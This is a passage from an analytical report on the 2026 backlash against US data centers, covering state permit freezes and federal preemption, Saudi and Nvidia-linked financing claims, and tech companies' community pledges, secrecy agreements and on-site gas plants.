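Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggest in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that a statewide freeze could delay far more capacity than local restrictions. The firm had estimated in September that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW inside local restrictions faced delay. By November 1 it considered a prolonged permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to its national forecast, because it expects the state to account for close to 30% of the capacity added nationwide in 2028.

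The effect of a freeze depends on its length as well as its reach. The Texas permit freeze covered the country's largest market but lasted less than eight weeks, a delay many projects could absorb in their schedules. New York's may last a year or more but covers a much smaller market. Oregon's land order covered the whole state but affected no pending project that the state government knew of. Developers can also move to another state, so a state freeze may redirect construction more than it reduces it.

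### What Washington can override

President Trump, by contrast, signed an executive order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for large AI data centers, including those that add more than 100 MW of demand. In it, he told agencies to look for ways to exempt such projects from full environmental reviews, asked the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a standard permit for them, and offered federal land for construction.

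The order helps only projects that need federal approval, and some don't. A president can't cancel a town's zoning rule or a state's permit freeze by executive order alone, because that requires authority from Congress or the Constitution. A second order, in December 2025, called for a federal law that would override state regulation of AI but leave state rules on data center infrastructure in place, apart from general permitting reforms.

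Congress has more power. It can override local rules that interfere with interstate commerce, and it has done so for other infrastructure:

- **Cell towers.** The Telecommunications Act of 1996 leaves decisions on cell towers to local governments but forbids them to prohibit wireless service. They must also decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons for a refusal.
- **Gas pipelines.** A federal commission approves the routes of interstate pipelines, and a company with its approval can take private land along the route through the courts.

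A law on data centers modeled on the cell tower rules could outlaw permanent bans and long moratoriums while leaving towns free to regulate noise and setbacks. No federal law appears to do this. The SPEED Act, which the House of Representatives passed in December 2025, would shorten federal environmental reviews but not change local zoning.

The Constitution also bars Congress from ordering state or local officials to carry out a federal program, the Supreme Court has held. Congress could make a local ban unenforceable, but it couldn't order a town council to approve a data center.

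Federal law constrains state environmental permitting more than it constrains zoning, because states issue many environmental permits under federal programs. The Clean Air Act gives a state one year to grant or deny a complete application from a major new source of pollution in areas that meet federal air standards. A short freeze fits within that deadline, but one that lasted several years might not. New York reduced this risk by exempting applications that were already complete.

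Developers could also avoid local bans by building on federal land, which towns usually can't zone. But a private company there generally still needs state air and water permits, so its project could be subject to a statewide freeze like Oregon's.

### State overrides and lawsuits

States can override local bans far more easily than the federal government can, and West Virginia did so for data centers in 2025. A state can also block data centers in towns that want them, as New York may be doing in Massena.

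Developers have so far mostly sued towns and counties. A state has its own lawyers and can usually outlast a developer in court. A takings claim would probably be as weak against a temporary state freeze as against a local moratorium.

Developers might do better to argue that a governor can't suspend permitting that a statute requires an agency to carry out. This looks more promising in Oregon, where Kotek conceded that the state lacks authority for a statewide moratorium, than in New York, where the legislature had just voted for a stricter halt. But a win would be of little use unless it came before the freeze ended, and the Texas freeze ended before most courts could have heard a full case.

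Many companies may instead argue with each other over who pays for the delay. Troutman advised businesses with commitments tied to ERCOT's schedule to check their contract terms on changes in the law and on delays caused by events beyond their control. A contractor or lender that agreed to a fixed date may have a right to compensation or to withdraw.

### Whether towns should decide

Before Kotek froze any permits, she supported moratoriums set by local governments and said that they were "doing the right thing", according to the Oregon Governor's Office. Local decisions give a say to neighbors, who have to live with the noise and the loss of farmland and who know the site better than state officials do. A town can also judge whether the tax revenue is worth the disruption. A statewide freeze removes that choice everywhere, including in places that want a data center.

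Local control also makes mistakes easier to contain. A foolish county ban does mostly local damage, and other counties can learn from it, while a mistaken statewide freeze in Texas could delay a large part of the national buildout.

A town's decision on a data center affects people who have no vote there. Exhaust from gas turbines drifts across county lines, neighboring towns may draw on the same river, and customers across a region share the cost of new power plants. Small towns also have to negotiate with some of the world's largest companies, often with no engineers of their own. And because developers can make towns compete for a project, towns may offer larger tax breaks than they would if they could agree on a limit.

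A state can address some of these problems without stopping construction. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 made data centers more accountable for the cost of their electricity. Kotek's office says the law has raised rates for data centers by 29% and lowered them for all other customers of Portland General Electric, which serves much of the Portland area. A town moratorium couldn't have done this, because towns don't usually set electricity rates.

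The evidence therefore favors having states set rules on electricity costs, river water and air pollution, and having towns decide whether a particular site is too close to homes. Texas would have to give its counties more power to divide the decision this way. Towns and counties in New York and Oregon already have that power, and the freezes give state officials time to write the state rules.

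## The financing claim of August 2026: Saudi banks and Nvidia's lenders

The Next Web's August 2026 article combined news of the bans with two stories about financing. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had enlisted six investment firms to help customers buy its chips, and Saudi Arabia's planned data centers needed more debt than the kingdom's banks could supply. All three stories appeared within 48 hours, and The Next Web concluded that chips had stopped being the bottleneck "some time ago".

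The article also reported that New York had banned construction outright, but Executive Order 62 did not do that. Its claim about Saudi banks is similarly exaggerated. The source, *Financing Saudi Arabia's Data Center Build-Out*, is a guide for developers by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal. It estimates that building half of the announced Saudi pipeline by 2030 would take "broader syndication than Saudi banks have previously assembled for this sector", which means that more lenders would have to share the loans.

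Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026) described this as more debt than the banks were "likely to be willing to assemble themselves". The Next Web wrote in its summary that it was more than the banks "can supply", and in its headline that they "cannot fund" the data centers. Through these retellings, a remark about what Saudi banks had done before became a claim about what they could do, although Alvarez & Marsal had concluded, "Capital is not the constraint."

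### How developers pay for a data center

A developer covers part of a project's cost with equity, which is its own and its investors' money, and borrows the rest. Gearing is the share it borrows. Suppose a data center costs $1 billion and earns $100 million a year after running costs, and the developer can borrow at 7%. With 50% gearing, it pays $35 million a year in interest and keeps $65 million, a 13% return on $500 million of equity. With 75% gearing, it keeps $47.5 million, but the equity is $250 million, so the return is 19%.

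High gearing is riskier, though. If income falls by half, to $50 million, the developer with 50% gearing still has $15 million left after interest. With 75% gearing, the interest is $52.5 million, so the developer is $2.5 million short.

Lenders therefore look for an anchor customer to pay the rent, meaning a tenant whose long contract covers most of the site. Alvarez & Marsal recommends one with strong credit or state backing that takes 60% to 80% of the initial capacity for at least seven years and pays a minimum even if it leaves the space empty. Without such a contract, the bank has to rely on the developer's forecast.

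The developer takes out a construction loan and draws on it as the work proceeds. This is the riskiest stage because the building earns nothing yet, so banks want a contractor to commit to a fixed price and completion date and to pay for delays. Once the data center opens, the construction loan converts to a longer one. The developer's payments usually don't pay off that loan, so a lump sum is due at the end. The developer refinances to pay it, often with insurers or pension funds that charge less because tenants are already paying rent. If credit is tight when the lump sum comes due, the developer may have to accept a much higher interest rate or sell the data center.

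Few banks want to hold a large construction loan alone. In a syndication, one or more banks arrange the loan and other lenders take shares of it. Saudi developers can also issue sukuk, securities that comply with Islamic rules against charging interest, or borrow from private credit funds, which accept some risks that banks refuse.

### What Saudi Arabia would need to borrow

Alvarez & Marsal calculates two cases, assuming that data centers cost $11 million to $14 million per MW and that debt funds 50% to 75% of the cost. It compares the smaller case with the SAR 3.4 trillion (about $907 billion) that Saudi banks have lent to the private sector.

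| | Growth to about 1 GW by 2030 | Half the announced pipeline by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New capacity | 620 MW | 2.5–3 GW |
| Cost without servers | $7–9 billion | $28–42 billion |
| Debt | $3.5–7 billion | $14–32 billion |
| Debt as a share of private-sector bank loans | 0.4–0.8% | 1.5–3.5% |

The smaller case contains an error that makes the debt slightly too high. The guide puts existing capacity at 410 MW, so growth to 1 GW would add 590 MW. The Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) reports 467 MW in early 2026 in *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026), which would leave only about 530 MW to build and reduce the debt a little further.

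Even $32 billion is a small share of Saudi banks' existing loans. Growth in lending is a tougher comparison, because a bank can't call in existing loans to finance a data center. If total loans grew by 5% a year, they would increase by about $45 billion annually. Spread over four years, the larger case would take 8% to 18% of that growth, which is a lot for one new industry but not obviously impossible.

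Alvarez & Marsal estimates that $100 billion to $150 billion of projects under Vision 2030, the kingdom's plan to make its economy less dependent on oil, are also competing for bank loans. That is 11% to 17% of the banks' current loan book, so the data centers would add fairly little to the existing demand for loans.

The most important omission is the servers, since the $11 million to $14 million per MW covers only the building, power equipment and cooling. In August 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the full cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion would go to Nvidia. At that price, 2.5 to 3 GW would cost $125 billion to $180 billion. If the same share were borrowed, the debt would be $63 billion to $135 billion, equal to 7% to 15% of Saudi banks' private-sector loans.

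Saudi banks probably could not fund that much alone. They probably won't have to, because not every data center will hold the most expensive AI chips, and tenants often buy their own servers. Amazon, for example, can pay for equipment in Saudi Arabia with money it earns or borrows elsewhere. The $32 billion behind the "cannot fund" headline excludes servers, though the headline would be easier to defend if it were about them.

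The larger case may also overestimate how much developers will build. DataVolt, a Saudi developer, has committed $5 billion to a 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, part of the planned city of NEOM. At the guide's prices, $5 billion would pay for about 360 to 455 MW, so the rest of the campus still needs funding.

Alvarez & Marsal sells advice on raising debt, and the guide ends with a list of those services. The firm benefits if developers believe that the money exists but is hard to get without expert help, which is roughly what the guide concludes. The guide also argues that Saudi Arabia has too little data center capacity, at 12 watts per person compared with about 50 in the United States. The comparison is weak evidence of Saudi demand, because American data centers serve customers around the world.

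The guide is also inconsistent about what limits construction. It says the kingdom has enough power and that financing is becoming the main concern, but later calls grid connection "the binding consideration in the Kingdom". A place can have plenty of power plants and still be slow to connect new sites, as developers have found in Texas.

### DataVolt, Humain and the turn to outside investors

A much smaller DataVolt project shows how an anchor customer can help a developer get bank loans. In June 2026 the company was close to securing about $500 million for a 44 MW data center in east Riyadh. Humain, the AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, had agreed to take 36 MW, or 82% of the site. Banks were expected to provide about three quarters of the cost. If the $500 million is the banks' share, the project would cost about $670 million, or $15 million per MW, slightly above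 the guide's range.

Alvarez & Marsal treats the deal as proof that loans follow once a developer has an anchor tenant. The deal is good evidence that Saudi banks will lend to data centers on those terms. But building half the announced pipeline would take about 57 to 68 projects of this size, and there may not be enough tenants with strong credit. If Humain is the anchor tenant for many of those projects, the banks will depend on one state-owned company to pay the rent.

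Humain's finances therefore matter to the banks. The Public Investment Fund, which has about $900 billion, set up the company in May 2025 and has paid for most of its growth. In January 2026 the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed on a non-binding framework to provide Humain with up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW of data centers, GulfBase (2026) reported. The full amount would cover only about 34% to 44% of the data centers' cost, excluding servers. The fund's chief executive, Esmail Alsallom, said such projects often need money before they meet the conditions for ordinary loans. This supports a weaker claim than The Next Web's, that banks alone may not fund the riskiest early stages.

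By September, Humain was looking for private investors and had begun preparing to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that it was also seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data center fund. Kurt Davis Jr., who wrote the Alvarez & Marsal guide, told Hancock that the Public Investment Fund had explicitly asked its companies to "reduce their draw on the sovereign".

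If Humain used the $2.5 billion as equity and borrowed at the debt ratios in the guide, it could pay for roughly 360 to 910 MW of capacity, excluding servers. The company plans 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, so it would need several more rounds of funding. Some private money has already arrived. The Saudi ministry lists an SAR 11 billion (about $2.9 billion) partnership between Humain and the investment firm Blackstone. KKR, another investment firm, has earmarked part of a $192 billion infrastructure fund for technology projects in the Gulf.

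Humain may want outside investors for access to chips as well as money. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that American investors could help the company keep its access to American technology. The United States lets the Emirati company G42 buy advanced chips without a license until 2027, but Saudi companies don't have that status. Access to chips therefore still limited data center plans in Saudi Arabia, the country The Next Web used as an example of capital replacing chips as the limit.

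Investors also have to consider war. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Humain said in September that its plans were still on schedule despite the war between the United States and Iran. But lenders may ask for a higher return, especially on loans of a decade or more.

### Nvidia's $500 billion plan

On August 10, Nvidia (2026) announced that Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR would help raise more than $500 billion for its customers "over time". The firms had signed memorandums of understanding and still had to negotiate final agreements.

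The plan relies on financing vehicles, which are companies set up to buy and own the chips. Roytburg (2026), in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*, explains that a vehicle would raise money from investors, buy chips and data center equipment, lease them to an AI company, and use the rent to repay its lenders. The investment firms arrange the debt and sell much of it to insurers and pension funds, which want steady income to cover payments due decades from now.

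This is useful mainly to AI companies that can't borrow cheaply in their own names. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were expected to spend about $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026). They can pay for much of this from their profits, but OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller cloud companies can't do the same. Nvidia wants those companies as customers partly because its largest buyers are developing their own chips.

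The Next Web called the plan "an admission" that there was a limit to how much Nvidia could underwrite by itself. Competition with Broadcom, a rival chipmaker, seems to have been at least as important a reason for the plan. In June, Apollo and Blackstone had announced $35 billion of financing for Broadcom chips that Anthropic would use. *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia* (Pitcher, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says that Huang was irate because his own talks with lenders were moving slowly, and that he wanted a bigger deal fast.

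Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that no deals had been signed when Nvidia made the announcement, and that the $500 billion figure combined deals under discussion with forecasts of demand. The plan had no time frame. Goldman Sachs, Apollo and Blackstone had been working on it for months, but learned only days before the announcement that three other firms were joining.

Lenders were eager to take part at that point. JPMorgan was discussing how it could join, and Goldman Sachs estimated that AI accounted for nearly a quarter of new borrowing by US companies with strong credit ratings. Capital does not seem scarce when one industry can borrow that much, but borrowing on this scale may soon make investors want to limit how much AI debt they hold.

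### Who loses if demand falls

Nvidia offered, in some cases, to protect lenders against part of the fall in its chips' value, up to 25% of a project. Suppose a financing vehicle buys $1 billion of chips with $200 million from shareholders and $800 million from lenders, and Nvidia guarantees up to $250 million. Two years later, the AI company leasing the chips goes bankrupt while the vehicle still owes its lenders $500 million.

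If only that company is in trouble, the vehicle might sell the chips to a competitor for $300 million. Nvidia would cover the remaining $200 million of debt, and the lenders would lose nothing. But if demand for AI has fallen everywhere, the chips might sell for only $100 million. Nvidia would then pay its full $250 million and the lenders would lose $150 million. In both cases the shareholders would lose their investment.

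The actual deals could work differently, and a guarantee of the chips' value might not cover missed rent. Before the announcement, The Next Web's *Nvidia is pulling Wall Street into the AI buildout* asked who would absorb the loss if demand never arrived. According to Webull's *Nvidia's $500 Billion Financing Plan*, Nvidia did not specify who would bear the loss if a borrower defaulted.

Being able to lease the chips to someone else protects lenders well if one company fails, but much less if demand falls across the industry. Nvidia's guarantee has a similar weakness. The company earned $64.9 billion in the third quarter, so it could pay $125 billion, a quarter of the $500 billion, from about six months of profit. But those profits would shrink if AI companies stopped buying chips.

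In a post defending the plan, Nvidia pointed out that its A100 chip, introduced in 2020, was still in commercial use. The hourly price of a one-year rental of the newer H100 had risen from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. This is good evidence that older chips can keep their value, but only while demand is growing. The rising prices also seem to conflict with The Next Web's view that chips were no longer a bottleneck. However, customers were renting chips that were already installed, so the increase could instead reflect a shortage of data centers with enough power to run them.

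Insurers and pension funds would hold much of the debt, so some of the losses could fall on people saving for retirement. Roytburg quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who found it "nerve-racking" to involve money that is supposed to be safe. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) says lenders to AI projects are also assuming that politics won't seriously restrict data center construction. A local ban could therefore hurt investors elsewhere if a vehicle had bought chips for a building in that town.

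### The charge of circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier helps fund purchases of its own products. This can make demand look stronger than it is, and it leaves the supplier exposed if its customers fail. Critics had accused Nvidia of this well before August. The company had invested in customers such as the cloud company CoreWeave, and had committed more than $40 billion to stakes in AI companies in 2026. *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) says that in July Nvidia was offering to guarantee smaller cloud companies' financing in return for a share of their revenue. Analysts at UBS said the August plan also raised concerns about circular financing.

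Nvidia replied that the plan addresses the problem because outside firms would supply the money and decide for themselves whether each customer could repay it. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley agreed that this eased the concern. Thompson described Nvidia's guarantee as partly a price cut, since it uses the company's profits to lower its customers' borrowing costs. Unlike an ordinary discount, the guarantee costs Nvidia money only if the chips lose too much value.

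Webull compares the plan with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent heavily to customers, many of which later went bankrupt. By the end of 2000, nine suppliers had extended about $25.6 billion in financing. The headline's "20 times" comes from dividing $500 billion by that figure. The comparison exaggerates Nvidia's exposure, because most of the $500 billion would come from outsiders. If Nvidia guaranteed a full 25% of every project, its guarantees would total $125 billion, about five times the telecom figure without adjusting for inflation.

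Nvidia's reply is fairly convincing about the plan but not about the company's other deals. In August, Nvidia also announced a $105 billion guarantee for PORTS-Pike, an OpenAI data center campus under construction in Ohio. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). That guarantee alone is about four times the telecom suppliers' total, and it is much closer than the plan to what the critics describe.

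### Commitments kept off the balance sheet

Financing vehicles also make it harder to see how much technology companies owe. Mealha (2026), in *What Nvidia's $500 billion Wall Street deal signals about the AI boom*, describes the plan as a way for these companies to build data centers without putting the cost on their balance sheets, which list what a company owns and owes. Apollo had arranged the Broadcom deal so that the debt would not appear on Broadcom's balance sheet.

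The Next Web put such commitments by large technology companies at around $1.65 trillion, but it didn't name a source or explain what the figure included. Such estimates often count leases that have not yet begun. If a company agrees to rent a data center for 15 years at $1 billion a year, starting in 2028, it has committed $15 billion. But under US accounting rules, the lease does not become a liability on its balance sheet until the company can use the building.

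Much of a $1.65 trillion total could be rent due over many years, so it would not mean that the companies have secretly borrowed that amount. The total would still matter to lenders if AI revenue disappointed, because a company usually can't cancel a long lease just because it no longer needs the space.

### The plan after the autumn fall in AI shares

Lenders grew more cautious in the autumn. On October 1, Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reported that banks and investors valued the chips at less than Nvidia did, which reduces how much a vehicle can borrow against them. If a bank lends 70% of the chips' value and values $1 billion of chips at $800 million, the vehicle gets $560 million instead of $700 million and has to raise the other $140 million elsewhere.

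AI shares then fell sharply, including on November 5, partly in reaction to the midterm elections. Nvidia's board had also ousted Huang, and the company's value fell from $5.5 trillion in August to just under $4 trillion by mid-November. *Jensen Huang*, Fortune's page of coverage about him, attributes a one-third fall in Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio to his downfall. The drop in Nvidia's shares is therefore poor evidence of a general shortage of money for AI.

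On November 18, Pitcher and colleagues reported that the six firms had not yet provided any money under the plan. The memorandums were only a few pages long and did not commit the firms to raise anything, according to a Chinese summary of the Journal's reporting, 金融界's *华尔街承诺为英伟达动员5000亿美元融资，至今尚未投放一分钱* (2026). Huang had originally wanted $1 trillion. The firms were discussing a first loan secured by a customer's Nvidia chips, but did not expect to complete it before 2027.

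The main obstacle was the division of risk. Nvidia would guarantee no more than 25% of a project's cost, and investors wanted more. Apollo and Blackstone had provided $35 billion in a deal where Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt, and in August Blackstone was already sounding out investors for a second deal of more than $30 billion. Anthropic may simply have been a safer borrower than some of Nvidia's customers, but the Broadcom deal still suggests that investors would have lent to those customers if Nvidia had guaranteed more.

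Access to capital therefore limited weaker AI companies, particularly those that needed someone else to guarantee their debts. There is much less evidence that it limited the largest technology companies, which build many of the data centers that American towns are fighting over.

*Kevin O'Leary Says "The Bank Of Nvidia Is Closed"* (Tiarsmith, November 23, 2026) reports that Nvidia's own guarantees partly filled the gap. O'Leary, a television investor, predicted that this support would end. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said the company would keep supporting customers but was taking "a very strong look" at which ones. She had reportedly already cut the OpenAI guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion.

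Kress also said that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. If a project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing. If a town or state blocks a site early enough, the developer could lose Nvidia's guarantee as well as the land.

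## How companies responded: money, on-site power and new locations

The largest technology companies had plenty of money in 2026, and they offered some of it to the places where they wanted to build. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend more than $600 billion on capital projects that year, mostly on American data centers, according to *It's impossible to build without them* (Huamani, 2026). Some developers also planned power plants that bypass the grid, or moved their projects to places more likely to accept them.

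### What the companies promised

| Company | Date in 2026 | Money | Promise on electricity costs | Secrecy agreements with governments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | January 13 | No total | Ask for rates that cover its costs, and pay for grid upgrades | Ended |
| OpenAI | August 7 | None stated | Pay for the infrastructure its projects need | Not mentioned |
| Meta | August 10 | $1 billion | Build generation wherever it invests | Under review |
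| Amazon | October 2 | More than $1 billion over five years | Not raise local bills | Ended |
| Google | November and December | $10 million in West Virginia, plus aid in Georgia | Help households with energy costs | Ended |

Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) has the most detailed terms. The company promised not to ask towns for lower property taxes, to replenish more water than it uses, and to publish its water use for each region. The plan covers data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, so it may not apply to space the company rents from other developers. The tax promise covers only local property tax, while many of the largest subsidies are state sales tax exemptions.

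OpenAI (2026) wrote to Governor Abbott four days after he ordered the Texas audit. It promised to favor closed-loop cooling and share accurate information about its projects, but gave no amounts or deadlines. It also said that Abbott's standards "largely reflect practices already embedded" in its work, which suggests that it did not expect to change much.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the $1 billion fund in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. A company spokesman told Mirror Indy that the fund would be available in every American community where Meta owns and operates a data center. Amazon's money is for community college, job training and home energy upgrades, according to Osmonbekov's *Amazon's answer to data center backlash* (2026). Google made its latest offer on December 2, combining plans for a $17 billion campus in Georgia with training for electricians and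 help with energy bills (The American Bazaar, *Google plans $17 billion Georgia data center, promises jobs and energy aid*, 2026).

### What the money comes to

Meta is building a 1 GW campus in Lebanon, Indiana, for more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026). In February the company promised $1 million a year for 20 years to help families in need with energy costs, more than $75 million for water and sewer systems, and about $45 million for roads.

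That is about $140 million, or $140,000 per megawatt and 1.4% of the campus's cost. Most of it pays for pipes and roads that the campus probably needs anyway. The help with energy costs comes to only $20,000 per megawatt, which would be worth $37 a year to each of Boone County's roughly 27,000 households. But that money is for families in need, and if 2,000 of them qualified, each would get $500 a year.

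Nobody can value the $1 billion fund in the same way, because Meta did not say how long it would run or how many communities would share it, as The Next Web's *Meta is giving $1bn to data centre towns* pointed out. If 25 communities shared it equally over 10 years, each would get $4 million a year. The fund equals about 1.7% of Meta's 2025 profit but is more than ten times the $94 million the company had given in direct grants to its data center communities worldwide (Meta, 2026).

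Amazon's program may not increase its spending. The company said it had already spent more than $1 billion over three years in communities with many of its data centers, according to KOAA's *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash against rollouts* (2026). That is over $330 million a year, while the new pledge is about $200 million a year. Amazon may be counting different things in the two totals, or the new money may come on top of the old.

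Communities can receive far more from taxes than from company gifts. Zuckerberg's main example was Richland Parish, Louisiana, where teachers received $50,000 bonuses after Meta began building its Hyperion campus. The money came from a one-cent sales tax that the parish created in 1968. Meta's first sales tax payment was $22.4 million, more than the parish normally collected in a year. But the tax applies to construction spending, and construction is due to end in 2030. The median home price in the parish also rose from about $105,000 in November 2024 to $295,000 in May 2026, which benefits owners but hurts renters and prospective buyers.

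Meta's latest agreement with the utility Entergy Louisiana is forecast to save the utility's customers more than $2 billion, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. This is the largest benefit for households in these offers. Entergy Louisiana has about 1.1 million customers, so the savings would average around $1,800 each, or about $7.50 a month if spread over 20 years.

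### Which promises bind

A resident probably couldn't sue Amazon or Microsoft for breaking a promise made in a blog post. The promise becomes enforceable when a regulator writes it into an electricity rate or a town writes it into a development agreement or rezoning conditions. The 17 conditions on Project Sail in Georgia bind its developer this way, while OpenAI's letter is mostly a statement of intent.

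Microsoft's promise on electricity costs depends partly on state regulators. The company can ask to pay higher rates, but a state commission has to approve them. In Wisconsin, Microsoft supports a new rate that would charge "Very Large Customers" the cost of the electricity needed to serve them. Once in force, such a rate would also apply to competitors that had made no such promise.

Abbott likewise didn't rely on OpenAI's goodwill. He told Texas's utility commission and grid operator to make sure data centers pay for their electric infrastructure, according to Elgin Courier's *Open AI commits to comply with Gov. Abbott’s data center standards* (2026). Meta's fund has no comparable enforcement. The company had not explained who would choose the projects or audit the spending, or whether a town that refused a data center could still get money.

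### Secrecy agreements

Nondisclosure agreements were common when the backlash began. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed such agreements and dealt with apparent shell companies that hid the developer's identity.

Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using the agreements, and Google and Amazon followed, according to *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* (Cooter, 2026). This promise is easier to keep than one about electricity bills because it depends only on the company, and it addresses one of the residents' best-supported complaints.

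The change may not make existing agreements public. In 2023 Amazon signed an agreement with Pima County, Arizona, that barred the county from revealing even that the two were in talks, except where public-records law required it. Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) reports that Amazon had not said whether it would release governments from agreements they had already signed. In Georgia, a local water authority's agreement with Google contained many pages of redactions, according to WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026).

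Other developers still use nondisclosure agreements and told Spotlight PA (2026) that such agreements are common in the industry. A technology company could therefore keep its own promise while a developer that finds sites for it still demands secrecy. Local rules can prevent this. Big Rapids Township, Michigan, bars its officials and employees from signing such agreements on matters of public interest, and Pima County now requires full disclosure in the 90 days before a vote, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*.

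### Power plants that bypass the grid

Developers can also respond to complaints about electricity bills by generating their own power. Amazon plans to do this in Pecos County, Texas, with the 7.65 GW gas plant it is backing. The company told reporters that the project "won't raise electricity costs for Texas families", according to The Next Web.

That is probably right about the grid, because households don't have to pay for new power lines or power stations to serve a campus that never connects. But if the plant emitted the 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year that its permits allow, it would burn roughly 1.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day, more than 1% of American production. That could raise fuel costs for other power plants. The effect in West Texas may be small, because the region often produces more gas than its pipelines can carry.

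The plant's emissions are a much larger problem. Its permit allows up to about as much carbon as 7 million cars emit, which is within the range that the Cornell study estimated for AI growth in the whole country. The plant may emit less, because Amazon may build only part of it or run it below capacity.

The rest of the exhaust does the most harm to people nearby. Far fewer people would breathe it in Pecos County, which has about 15,000 people in an area almost the size of Connecticut, than in Memphis, where xAI ran its turbines. The remote site does not reduce the effect on the climate.

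In his October post, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, dismissed complaints about pollution partly by saying that backup generators hardly ever run. InternetUA's *AWS припинила використовувати угоди про нерозголошення для дата-центрів* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on BBC News, contrasts this claim with the Texas permit. That may be true of backup generators, but it doesn't apply to a plant that powers a campus all day.

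Meta's Hyperion campus, by contrast, stays on the grid. Under an agreement with Entergy, Meta will fund seven new gas plants and three large batteries, and The Next Web counts ten gas plants for the campus in total. This protects other customers only if Meta keeps paying until Entergy has recovered the plants' costs, and gas plants often run for 30 years or more. Meta has also left RE100, a group of companies committed to renewable electricity, because it no longer met the group's criteria.

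In March, before OpenAI wrote to Abbott, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) sent a letter asking about air pollution from gas plants totaling 13 GW for four projects linked to the company. OpenAI's letter to Abbott mentions noise, light and traffic but not exhaust.

### Where refused projects go

A developer refused by a city can sometimes proceed on the same site under county jurisdiction. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, the data center covered by Amazon's agreement with Pima County. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, kept the site, which was in the unincorporated county, and went ahead with a cooling design that did not need the city's water.

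Other projects move a short distance. Clayco's may have moved from St. Charles, Missouri, to Festus. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected. In January 2026 the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant, where Microsoft was already building, approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data centers. Microsoft might have expanded there anyway.

No reliable figure seems to exist for how often a refused project reappears. The public trackers count bans or cancellations, and following a project to its next site is harder, especially when the developer uses code names and shell companies. Heatmap had counted more than 50 canceled data centers in 2026 by early August, over twice the 2025 pace. Some of those were probably alternative sites for the same project, so a cancellation does not always mean that a data center was lost or moved.

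The Next Web argued in August that limits on funding and local consent were pushing projects farther from where people live. Pew found that two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, which fits this argument, but cheap land and power also attract developers there.

A developer can also choose a state where towns have less power to refuse data centers, such as West Virginia. Companies may still want residents' goodwill there. In November, Google announced a $10 million program for home repairs and efficiency upgrades in the state (Google's *We're launching a $10 million Energy Impact Program in West Virginia* (2026)). At $10,000 a home, it would reach 1,000 homes.

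Little evidence suggests that companies have moved projects abroad because American towns refused them. Moving to another U.S. county is usually much easier than dealing with chip licenses and the risk of war in a place like Saudi Arabia.

### Where concessions worked and where they failed

Money did not prevent new moratoriums near Meta's Indiana campuses. Boone County passed a one-year moratorium in June, four months after Meta announced the Lebanon package. Jeffersonville, where Meta had given $150,000 to two nonprofits, passed one in August, the month Zuckerberg announced the fund. Residents there had complained of noise, light and traffic from construction. Meta's existing projects went ahead, so the company may have lost only the chance to build more.

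HMC StratCap's promises of tax revenue and a park also failed to persuade Monterey Park, California. Such offers are small compared with what opponents say they would accept. The whole Lebanon package is worth a little under $2,000 per county resident, while the median answer in the National Security Institute's survey was a $10,000 rebate.

Companies did better in two disputes where the project itself changed. Coweta County's commissioners approved Project Sail with conditions on its construction and eventual closure. In Festus, the council approved more land for CRG's data center after the company redesigned it. The evidence is limited because the Festus council had already voted for the project and the Coweta vote was close. The concessions also satisfied officials more than residents, some of whom are still fighting the projects.

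People who distrust the companies may find any offer less persuasive. Sam Burleigh, who helped start an opposition group in Montour County, Pennsylvania, called the companies' commitments "propaganda", Huamani reported.

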